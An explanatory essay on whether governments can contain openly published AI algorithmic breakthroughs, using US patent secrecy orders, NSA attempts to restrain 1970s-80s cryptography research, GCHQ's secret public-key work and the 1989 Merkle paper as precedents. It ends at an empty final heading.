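# Can Governments Contain an Algorithmic Breakthrough Once It Has Been Openly Published?

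## What it would mean to contain a published idea

An algorithmic breakthrough is a new method that lets people train or run AI systems much better or more cheaply, and that can be described in a few pages. Containing such an idea means that people whom a government wants to exclude cannot read, copy or use it, either permanently or for long enough to be useful. Governments were trying to contain technical ideas long before modern AI, and have used secrecy orders on patent applications, court bans on publication, export controls on program code and quiet requests to researchers. Containment is hardest once an author has posted the idea openly and strangers have saved copies.

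Progress in AI comes from data, algorithms and compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models). Better algorithms get more from the same data and compute. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, report that the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A limit on chips alone therefore constrains AI development less each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, counts continued algorithmic progress among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to.

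Some people already propose controls on the ideas themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would forbid its parties to share prohibited AI research, including by publishing or teaching it. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question what to do about a method that is already public.

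### Idea, code, weights and service

A government that wants to control an AI technique might try to control any of four things. The first is the idea, which is the method itself. The second is source code, which expresses the method as a program in the form people write and read, unlike the object code that machines run. The third is the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a finished model. The fourth is a service, which runs the model on the owner's computers and sends users answers without giving them the weights.

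A bakery has rough equivalents of all four. Suppose a baker discovers that a wet dough left overnight needs no kneading. That discovery is the idea, and the recipe card, with its quantities and oven temperatures, is the source code. The sourdough starter, which took weeks to mature, resembles the weights because a thief who gets a spoonful can grow the rest, but the baker can lock the jar away. The shop counter is the service, which the baker can close at any time. A customer who overhears the idea can take it home for free and repeat it to a neighbour, and the baker has no object to take back, although the neighbour still needs flour and an oven to use the idea.

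AI methods can spread in much the same way. Experts at a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, or splitting up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. This helps only while the knowledge is secret, and the study does not cover machine learning knowledge that is already public.

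The law can control source code more effectively than ideas. Copyright covers the code but not its underlying logic, as Linklaters' *Protecting proprietary algorithms in 2026*, a law firm's briefing, points out. In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic accidentally included a file that led to the full source code, nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines, in a release of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Copies spread across the code-hosting site GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic responded under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners demand the removal of copies from websites. Jenkins (2026) describes the scale of this response in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. Such notices work against verbatim copies but do little about what readers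 have learned of a program's design, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* links the episode to the creation of a rewrite called Claw-Code. Because this was a company using copyright, not a government using secrecy law, the case is evidence of how copies spread but offers little evidence about state power.

Weights are easier to guard before release, because a developer can keep them on a few secured servers. After an open release, anyone can copy them like any other file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights stay private, at hundreds of millions of dollars, and states that no theft of weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. Someone with the weights can run the model the same day, while someone with only the idea must first train a model but can then use the idea again in every later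 one.

A service is the simplest of the four to control, because a government need only reach its operator, who can refuse customers, filter requests or switch it off. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat training, the release of weights and access to a service as separate points at which a US regulator could require approval. They also argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them with one another, but probably does not cover weights, because they work as instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter, but if they are right, US law gives its strongest protection to algorithms, which are also the hardest of the four to recall.

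Controlling one object does not guarantee control of the others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that people with access to a model's weights can learn some of the methods behind them, and that outsiders can infer certain methods just by watching how a service behaves.

### When a government can act

The earliest opportunity to contain an idea comes before anyone except its discoverer knows it. In 1940 physicists who feared a German atomic bomb, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began to withhold papers from publication. Arvin Quist, whose history of security classification Mark and Scher draw on, thought the most important of these papers was probably one that reported how carbon absorbs neutrons. The measurement indicated that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned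 to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. The physicists who withheld their papers did so voluntarily, and much of the science behind the bomb was already in print.

Governments have another opportunity to contain an idea when its author files a patent application or submits a paper. At that point the idea is in a known office, only a handful of people there have read it, and the author has usually given a name and address. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists review before publication among 28 ways to police a future ban on some AI research. The US National Security Agency's effort to slow AI research on code-breaking, which VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is also an attempt to act before publication.

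For a while after publication, there is only one original at one address. Its host can take it down, but people who have read it will still know what it says. Others then make mirrors, which are copies of the file at another address or in another person's hands, so removing the original does not remove the content. GitHub users routinely make such copies, which are called forks. Under the policy in GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, a takedown notice against the original does not affect its forks unless the notice identifies each of them. Claude Code was mirrored within hours of publication. A few pages of text might well spread before any official had heard of them.

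A handful of US legal terms recur at these stages:

- A prior restraint is a government order that forbids publication in advance, as opposed to punishment afterwards. US courts presume such orders unconstitutional and allow them only in extreme circumstances.
- A secrecy order, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, forbids disclosure of what a patent application contains.
- Restricted Data is the category for nuclear weapons information, which is secret from the moment it exists, even when a private person creates it ("born secret").
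- An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign persons.
- The published exclusion takes technology that is already available to the public out of most export controls.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat any scheme for classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, and so to start from a presumption against it. They think a licensing system for model releases would probably survive a court challenge.

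### Five aims under one word

People who disagree about whether containment "works" often have different aims in mind. The strictest aim is to prevent publication, and a single leak defeats it. Removing copies can partly succeed, since a long campaign of takedown notices can make a file hard to find without eliminating it.

Export controls are meant to keep an idea from foreigners while leaving readers at home largely unrestricted. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives two reasons why this is difficult for AI. Basic machine learning algorithms have so many uses that most would fall outside the controls, even where the finished model is covered. Transfers are also almost always electronic, so export authorities seldom see them.

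A government can also try to stop people from using an idea they already know. Scher describes an international agreement under which inspectors would review the code for training runs on large, monitored groups of chips, looking for new methods relevant to frontier AI. A researcher might still learn a forbidden method but could not use it in the largest data centres. Secret data centres would escape the check. Scher also expects that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls that figure speculative.

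Buying time is the most modest aim and probably the most realistic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long an insight stays valuable before the field moves past it or someone else finds it, which they say can range from weeks to years. If compute needs halve every eight months, their figure for algorithmic progress, a rival who lacks a method that halves them is about eight months behind. For a method that cuts compute needs tenfold, or a little more than three halvings, the lag is around 27 months. These rough estimates assume that the rival shares in the rest of the field's progress and that progress continues at its average pace from 2012 to 2023. They still suggest that a short delay could matter for a large breakthrough but would hardly be worth the trouble for an ordinary one.

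Secrecy failed to keep other countries from learning how to build nuclear weapons, but other measures helped limit how many countries got them. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls that some US policymakers expected to keep their monopoly indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first explosion. President Kennedy later predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have the weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built or acquired them, although dozens could have. Treaties and controls on bomb material deserve much of the credit, and neither depended on the physics staying secret.

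### Five questions for every attempt

The same five questions help to explain why one attempt at containment held and another did not.

1. When did the government act? Before publication it may have to silence one author and a few reviewers. After mirroring it faces an unknown number of people, many of whom it cannot name.

2. Was there a single point to press on? This could be a patent office, a publisher, a website or a company whose cooperation would settle the matter. A draft treaty can create such points by making high-risk laboratories declare themselves, but it does not create one for a file that thousands of people have saved.

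3. Did its law reach the people who held the idea? National law mostly stops at the border, and inside it a constitution may protect the speaker. A government can have clear authority over the author and none over the person who runs the mirror.

4. Did using the idea need something scarce? Vermeer's comparison of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering found non-physical assets far harder to govern than physical ones, and found that effective regimes mostly concentrate on the physical. For AI, the scarce thing is usually compute. A training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress, although its holder could still pass it on to someone who has them. Scher adds that many ideas which do well in small experiments disappoint at scale, so that even finding out whether a method matters can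 take a lot of hardware. There is an important exception. Techniques that improve a model after its main training are often cheap, and a small team can apply them to models whose weights are already public.

5. Could others rediscover it? Independent rediscovery means that a second party finds the same result without access to the first party's work. The German physicists had their chance with graphite and missed it through a mistake in measurement, which is not something a government can plan on. In AI the odds look worse for the government. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them had taken less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide, the H100 being a standard AI chip, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The people able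 to push the frontier forward probably number in the tens of thousands, which at least puts a limit on how many a government would have to watch. That limit weakens as AI systems take over more of the research, because anyone who holds a capable system can copy it.

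## Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid inventors to disclose their own inventions without prior court approval of the order. Congress attached this power to the patent system because applicants get exclusive rights in return for describing their inventions well enough for a skilled person to make and use them, and the patent office normally publishes the descriptions. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer illustrated the problem for Congress with a copper-based paint that let warships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. He testified that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to analyse and copy it in any reasonable time, but that a patent application for it was "a book which tells the complete story". His testimony appears in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House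 Committee on Government Operations' report of an inquiry into the law.

Congress first allowed secrecy orders in 1917, but only in wartime. It dropped the wartime condition in 1940. By 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the temporary rules and open the files, so Congress wrote the present law. The House committee complained that Congress had never explained why the government needed the power in peacetime. Agencies went decades without having to reconsider old orders, because orders in force during a national emergency lasted until six months after it ended. The emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 did not end until September 1978.

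### From filing to secrecy order

Examiners with security clearances screen every patent application against a list of sensitive fields supplied by the defence agencies. The government keeps the current list secret, but the 1971 version is public. Nestor (2026) points out in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the 1971 list included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical warfare agents, so a private inventor could easily have been unaware that an application was sensitive.

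The next step depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, usually because its own employee or contractor made it. If it does, the agency tells the Commissioner of Patents that it wants an order. If not, the commissioner decides whether disclosure "might" harm national security and, if so, shows the application to the defence agencies. If the head of one of them believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the commissioner must issue the order. The House committee found that the patent office could do little more than try to talk an agency out of a request by pointing out that the invention was already in print. It also found that the defence agencies had delegated the decision to much lower-ranking officials.

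A secrecy order stops a patent from being granted and forbids disclosure of the invention. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, describes three types. The mildest lets the applicant file in certain foreign countries and use the technical data fairly widely, as long as this involves no illegal export. Another puts the application's contents under the same rules as classified documents. The third, a general order, covers cases that fit neither of the others. Each order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it any number of times.

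Anyone who wilfully breaks a secrecy order faces a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both. The commissioner may also treat the application as abandoned, in which case the inventor gets no patent. Inventors cannot avoid an order by filing abroad instead, because that requires a licence. They receive the licence automatically if the government has not acted within six months of the US filing, so in practice the agencies have six months to act.

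An inventor who objects can petition the patent office, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. After a refusal, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and another 20 to loosen one or permit some disclosure. The House committee learned of only three appeals that had reached the Commerce Department since 1958, and in all three the patent office lifted the order before the secretary ruled.

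The act also gives inventors a right to compensation for harm that the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. Inventors can claim compensation once the patent office finds that it would have granted a patent if not for the order. They apply to the agency that requested secrecy and can sue if they are not satisfied with its answer. They can also wait until the order ends and the patent issues, then sue without first applying to the agency.

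Few people have collected compensation for secrecy orders. The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, while the military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders since 1940. Some large companies did well. International Telephone and Telegraph, for example, settled for $1 million in 1961, plus yearly licence fees, over a radar invention. But the defence agencies held that an inventor had lost nothing if the government was the only possible customer and did not use the invention. The House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Inventors with a civilian market must prove the value of something that the order kept them from selling. David Pelton Moore, who had invented a rubber-based explosive, was under an order for about a year from March 1956. He testified that the order ended the United Mine Workers' interest in financing production.

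### How many orders there are

The figures below are the patent office's, as published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. They cover fiscal years 2020 to 2024, each ending in September. "John Doe" orders are imposed on private inventors whose work had no government backing.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New John Doe orders |
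|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The jump in 2024 came mostly from the Navy, which sponsored 168 of the new orders, and the Air Force, which sponsored 113. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, sponsored two, after none in the previous four years. The number of John Doe orders varies a good deal. There were none in 2024, but the Federation of American Scientists counted 43 among the 85 new orders of 2018. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a talk by a patent attorney, gives 18 John Doe orders and a total of 6,543 orders in force for fiscal 2025, but names no source for either.

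All of these numbers are small beside the flow of applications. The patent office receives about 600,000 a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). At that rate about one application in 1,700 led to an order in 2024. Over the five years in the table, John Doe orders averaged about 15 a year, or one for every 40,000 applications. (IPWatchdog puts the total at about 50 orders a year, which fits 2020 and 2021 but is far too low for 2024.)

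A larger share of applications received secrecy orders when the House committee investigated. In fiscal 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies and issued 243 orders, or about one for every 440 applications. Of those 243 applications, 200 already bore classification markings when they arrived, while the order may have surprised the applicant in the other 43 cases. The act has therefore mostly kept secret what the government or its contractors already regarded as secret.

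### The Davida and Nicolai orders

In April 1978, inventors were surprised by two secrecy orders that the NSA had requested. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders, and the foundation that handles the university's patents had applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida, a graduate student and the foundation received a secrecy order by post. Under the order, they faced prison and a fine if they discussed the device with anyone but government agents. The order contained no reason, no end date and no explanation of how to appeal.

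Davida could not see how to comply. He first heard of the order in a telephone call that students waiting in his office overheard. His department's secretary may have sent the technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a proposal to the National Science Foundation. The order nevertheless required him to name the people who had received the report. He worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it, and that naming colleagues would bring them under the order too.

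The university's chancellor wrote to the director of the National Science Foundation for help. Before any reply came, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story, the *New York Times* picked it up, and within days newspapers across the country ran it. On 15 June, eight weeks after the secrecy order arrived, Davida received a single paragraph cancelling the order.

The other order covered a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, which would let people talk by radio or telephone without being overheard. They had applied for a patent on 20 October 1977 and received their order at about the same time as Davida. Both orders came almost exactly six months after filing, just before the automatic licence to file abroad would have taken effect, which may explain the timing. Nicolai went to the press and accused the NSA of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy. The patent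 office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980, which made the scrambler's design public.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, gave the House committee different explanations for the two reversals. In Davida's case, he testified, the agency had tried to "hold the line that had clearly already been passed by", and a middle-level employee had been able to make the decision. In the scrambler's case, he said, NSA staff had disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and the procedure had required a quick decision. He thought the law was sound but had been used carelessly. His account is plausible, especially for Davida, whose report was already in unknown hands, but it leaves out the publicity that came before both reversals and probably hastened them. Inman conceded that the secrecy order had helped sell the scrambler, because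 buyers could reason that a device the NSA wanted to restrict must be good.

The legality of Davida's order was also in doubt. Under the act, when a government agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may request secrecy. The House committee objected that the patent office was letting the military see patent applications in which the National Science Foundation held the interest. The foundation had paid for some of Davida's research, so the objection may apply to his case. Nobody tested it, because the order had been lifted by the summer.

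### Challenges in court

As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether any secrecy order was justified, and the Justice Department had never prosecuted anyone for disclosing an invention covered by one. When Congress asked whether the act was constitutional, the department declined to give an opinion.

The case against John Doe orders is that they are prior restraints, which US courts presume unconstitutional. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought them particularly vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge for this reason. Nestor compares them with the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the government's own classified history of the Vietnam War. Nestor argues that if the government could not suppress a document it had written and classified itself, it should find it harder still to suppress a private person's idea.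 The argument would also apply to an AI method if Mark and Scher are right that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms.

Nestor accepts that some inventions would be dangerous enough to justify an order, so the act as a whole may well survive even if a particular order does not. Another defence is that the applicant chose to apply. Peter Rosenberg, a patent lawyer and examiner whom the House committee quotes, reasoned that government inspection is a condition of every patent and does the applicant no harm. This argument supports the screening better than the order. Under the patent office's rules, an order covers the subject matter of an application and continues even if the applicant abandons the application, so an inventor cannot regain the freedom to speak by giving up the patent.

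Courts have had little chance to choose between these views. Nestor searched two legal databases and found only two relevant cases alleging a First Amendment violation. In one, *Clark v. United States* (2014), the plaintiff had no lawyer and never identified a secrecy order. In the other, *Damnjanovic v. United States Department of the Air Force* (2015), the plaintiffs had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. They sought compensation for the time they had spent under a secrecy order and asked the court to declare that the order had violated their freedom of speech. The Air Force replied that the order had ended, so the injury was in the past. The court agreed and dismissed the free speech claim without deciding whether the order had been constitutional.

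That leaves inventors to sue while an order is in force, when they cannot freely discuss the invention and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out or end the case. A federal appeals court held in *Halpern v. United States* (1958) that a closed trial is possible if it creates no serious risk of revealing military secrets. An inventor may already have made a First Amendment argument this way, in a case that is still under seal. In the public cases, though, the orders that inventors fought hardest tended to be rescinded before a judge could rule on them. The agencies may prefer to avoid a precedent, or weak orders may attract the most resistance. The constitutional question is still open after more than 70 years.

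### Where the act stops

Patent screeners can review an invention only if someone files an application for it. The Army's Signal Corps took advantage of this in 1937, when it judged two inventions by its cryptologist William Friedman so important that it filed no application for them, not even a secret one. For nuclear weapons, Congress removed the dependence on filing by making Restricted Data secret from the moment it exists. The House committee found no evidence that any law did this for private ideas in cryptography.

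An order also does little to restrain people who already know of the invention. The criminal penalty applies only to those who know of the order and wilfully disclose the invention. For example, a stranger who collected Davida's technical report in March 1978 and passed it on in May without knowing of the order would have committed no offence under the act.

Prior publication makes a secrecy order largely pointless. The NSA's director acknowledged that if Davida had published in an academic journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". US patent law lets inventors publish first and file within a year, as the inventors of the RSA cipher did in 1977. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, in force since 2013, has weakened secrecy orders further by giving inventors a reason to publish sooner. An inventor who discloses early can now prevent a rival's later, independent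 disclosure from blocking the patent.

Inventors could also publish up to a year before filing under the old rules, so the effect of that reform is easy to overstate. Many other countries, including China and some in Europe, are much stricter about early disclosure, so a company that wants patents abroad still has good reason to file before it publishes. The act works best on such applicants.

Secrecy orders work better still when the government owns the idea. In 1980 six secrecy orders remained in force on cipher inventions from the 1930s, four of them Friedman's, and Inman testified that they still deserved protection. Radar was different because several countries had developed it independently. In July 1943 the US military banned all public mention of radar, and important radar patent applications were already under secrecy orders. But Germany and Japan already had the basic idea. By then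 German engineers had taken apart a captured British set, and the Japanese navy was using strips of metal screening to confuse American radar.

An AI researcher who posts a paper without filing for a patent gives the patent office no application to screen or place under an order, however alarming a defence agency finds the paper. A company that files and posts on the same day is almost as hard to stop, because filing does not by itself oblige anyone to keep quiet, and Davida and Nicolai's orders took six months to arrive. By then, copies of a useful AI method would have spread widely, and an order would silence its authors while everyone else went on discussing it. Six months is also most of the time the field as a whole takes to halve the compute it needs, which is eight months by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' figures.

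The act could still apply to a developer that files a patent application before publishing its method and keeps the method confidential in the meantime. An order might then remain in effect for years, provided that nobody else found the method and published it. The developer might get no compensation, because the right to claim it begins only when the patent office finds that the invention deserves a patent. The military's own records showed that it often obtained orders on inventions that were plainly unpatentable. Mathematical methods have long had trouble qualifying for patents, and in 1978 Justice Department lawyers doubted that anyone could patent a cryptographic algorithm at all.

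## Asking cryptographers not to publish, 1975 to 1989

The secrecy orders on Davida's and Nicolai's inventions were a small part of a larger dispute. For about twenty years, the NSA had held a near monopoly on the study of codes in the United States. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish on the subject, and they could send a paper to a journal without going through the patent office. No law clearly allowed the agency to stop such a paper, so after some false starts it settled on asking researchers not to publish.

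### What public-key cryptography does

In older ciphers the sender and the receiver share one secret key, so someone has to deliver it to both of them before they can communicate. Public-key cryptography removes that need. Each person has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.

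Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described the idea in "New Directions in Cryptography", published in November 1976. They also showed how two strangers can agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper listens to the whole exchange. Suppose Ann and Ben openly choose the numbers 3 and 17. Ann secretly picks 6, raises 3 to the sixth power, divides by 17 and announces the remainder, 15. Ben secretly picks 7, raises 3 to the seventh power, divides by 17 and announces the remainder, 11. Ann raises Ben's 11 to the sixth power, Ben raises Ann's 15 to the seventh, and after dividing by 17 both have a remainder of 8, which neither has announced. To find it, the eavesdropper must work out which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 15. That takes a minute with numbers this small, but nobody knew a practical way to do it with very large ones.

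In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced a full public-key cipher, RSA, named after their initials. It works because a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a quick way to recover the primes from the product. Like the Diffie-Hellman method, it can be described in a few pages.

The NSA thought open research could harm both its code-breaking and its code-making. Wallerstein (1982) explains in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that foreign governments might adopt ciphers the agency could not break, or learn that their present ones were weak. Research might also expose weaknesses in American codes, and cipher machines stay in service for decades. Some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War. The agency was also concerned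 about countries other than the Soviet Union, perhaps even more so. According to internal lectures the NSA printed in 1981, some information would be of little use to the Soviets, whose cryptography was already sophisticated, but extremely valuable to other countries.

The lecturer was much less impressed by public-key cryptography itself. It needed keys of about 1,000 bits and a lot of arithmetic, and a recipient could not easily tell who had sent a message. The agency was "not yet prepared to accept PKC as a wave of the future". Bomgardner writes in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre, that the Diffie-Hellman method now underlies billions of secure online banking and commercial transactions.

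### The Meyer letter and the RSA report

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. US export rules treated cipher equipment and related technical data as munitions. Meyer argued that many of the papers therefore needed government approval before publication. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* magazine soon found out he worked for the NSA.

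Many academics took the letter for an official threat. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that Meyer had written it on his own initiative, without prompting from any NSA official. The NSA gives the same account in its declassified history, but acknowledges that Meyer had been promoting the letter's idea within the agency, where it was one of several under consideration.

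Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded that the group could legally publish. The main doubt was over the Arms Export Control Act, since on a broad reading even a public talk might count as an export. It was unclear whether a prosecution on that basis would survive a First Amendment challenge. Hellman remembered being told less formally that Stanford would defend him, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Schwartz advised against letting Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own work, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. On 10 October 1977 the two stood silently on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, and the government took no action.

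*Scientific American* had already described the RSA cipher that August, and its inventors had offered their technical report to anyone who sent MIT a stamped, self-addressed envelope. They received 7,000 requests. Schneier (1996) writes in *Applied Cryptography* that the RSA paper was presented as planned and that nobody took action against the inventors, although their work had arguably helped foreign cryptography more than anything released since.

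The letter delayed none of these talks, but it frightened people. The Senate committee found no government harassment of researchers, but it thought the vague rules created uncertainty that was bad for scholarly work. Hellman also learned from the press coverage that academics could win this argument as long as they had it in public.

### From a draft law to a voluntary review

Bobby Inman became director of the NSA at about the time Meyer sent his letter. A panel of senior staff gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade companies and universities to cooperate voluntarily. He first sought a law, and the agency's lawyers drafted a bill that would let a new board restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years and would punish violations with up to five years in prison. Congress and the White House both wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade, and the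 bill made no progress. Hellman doubted that a law would have worked, because researchers would "give 100 talks before they submit it for publication".

Inman also met with researchers. At Berkeley he made no progress with a hostile audience for an hour, until Michael Heyman, the vice chancellor, asked the faculty to suppose that Inman was telling the truth and consider what they would do about it. From then on, according to the NSA, they discussed compromises. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He warned of "serious dangers" from uncontrolled publication, called for a dialogue, and said the government might sometimes have to restrict extremely sensitive work.

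The American Council on Education, which both sides trusted, set up a study group in 1980 with money from the National Science Foundation. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

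Under the system they recommended, the NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each one promptly, explaining as far as it could any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a ruling from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could decline to submit a paper or ignore the result without penalty. The system was therefore not a prior restraint, which is an order, although the NSA's history calls it a "procedure for prior restraint".

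George Davida, by then a member of the study group, cast the only vote against the voluntary scheme. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and he feared that the scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and thought that two of them had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction but does not say what the authors changed. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) counts "only a few requests for changes" since 1980 and finds no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. In 1989, however, an NSA spokeswoman said that the agency approved about 93 percent of the papers submitted, which leaves about one in 14 not approved. Her figure covered corporate as well as academic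 papers, which may explain part of the difference. None of these sources gives a total for papers withheld.

Accounts also differ on how long the scheme lasted. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied, while the National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996. It may have formally remained in place after many authors lost interest.

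The NSA was never satisfied. It most feared a "blockbuster" paper, one that reported a radical breakthrough and slipped past the reviewers, and it expected the danger to grow as more people entered the field. It had reason to doubt that it would recognise such a paper in time. The agency had reviewed and approved the application for the grant that later paid for Rivest's work on RSA. According to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". A proposal is harder to judge than a finished paper, but the two great breakthroughs of the period were both in print before the voluntary scheme began, so review could affect only later work.

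### A secret British discovery

Britain had kept the same ideas classified from the start. James Ellis, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, wrote two papers in 1970 on the possibility of what he called "non-secret encryption". The agency released them only decades later, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson described a scheme very like Diffie and Hellman's.

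Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the classified work on non-secret encryption. In June 1976 they presented the general concept at a conference, but had no practical way to carry it out. In July, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that they had little idea how to find one, but they found one a month later. On 15 October an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, wrote in an internal memorandum that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

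GCHQ kept its discovery secret for 27 years after Ellis's first papers, acknowledging it only in December 1997, but its lead over outside researchers was much shorter. Outsiders published the general idea six years after Ellis, the RSA method four years after Cocks, and Williamson's scheme two years after him. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention.

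This is a clearer test of secrecy than most, because no leak, theft or court case complicates it. A small group of cleared employees kept quiet, but groups at Stanford and MIT, with a commercial problem in mind, independently made the same discoveries. Hellman was working on ciphers because he could see that computers and communications were merging, and that businesses would need protection governments were not going to provide. The German physicists who mismeasured graphite, by contrast, had missed their chance at rediscovery.

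As late as 1981, the NSA's lecturer was only hoping that the agency might "eventually find some use" for public-key methods. If that was the general view, the two agencies had gained little from several years of exclusive knowledge, although they had at least delayed others' use of the methods.

### The Merkle paper

Ralph Merkle, one of the two students who had stood silently on the stage at Cornell, was working for Xerox in California by 1989. His paper "A Software Encryption Function" described two new ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, and a related tool for checking whether anyone had altered a file. Most good encryption then needed special hardware. Merkle estimated that the government's Data Encryption Standard ran 5 to 10 times slower in software than an equally secure cipher designed for software. His own design could encrypt 4 to 8 million bits a second on an ordinary workstation.

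Xerox showed Merkle's paper to government officials while seeking an export licence for a program. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that Xerox executives said the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that it not be published. The agency said it had no record of a review. Xerox then declined to let Merkle submit the paper to a journal.

By then several colleagues had copies for comment, and one of them, worried by the restriction, passed a copy to John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant in San Francisco. On 13 July, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989) announced that Gilmore was selling copies for $10 each. He argued that this made the paper a published work and so exempt from export control. About twenty minutes later he posted the full text on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that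 carried it to more than 8,000 sites around the world.

Gilmore wrote that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox. Xerox's vice president for research called the decision a business matter that had "nothing to do with N.S.A. pressure". The public record does not show who was right. Gilmore had claimed that Merkle wanted the paper released, but Merkle wrote to the sites that had received it to say that he disagreed with the posting. Gilmore faced no criminal charges, and Xerox said that it would not sue.

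Xerox, which employed Merkle and did business with the government, had complied with the request. The government had no such leverage over Gilmore, who pointed out in his post that he sold nothing to the NSA, that the work was neither classified nor government-funded, and that Xerox had handed out copies for months without conditions. He posted the paper the same day Merkle telephoned him with the news.

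### What the voluntary system depended on

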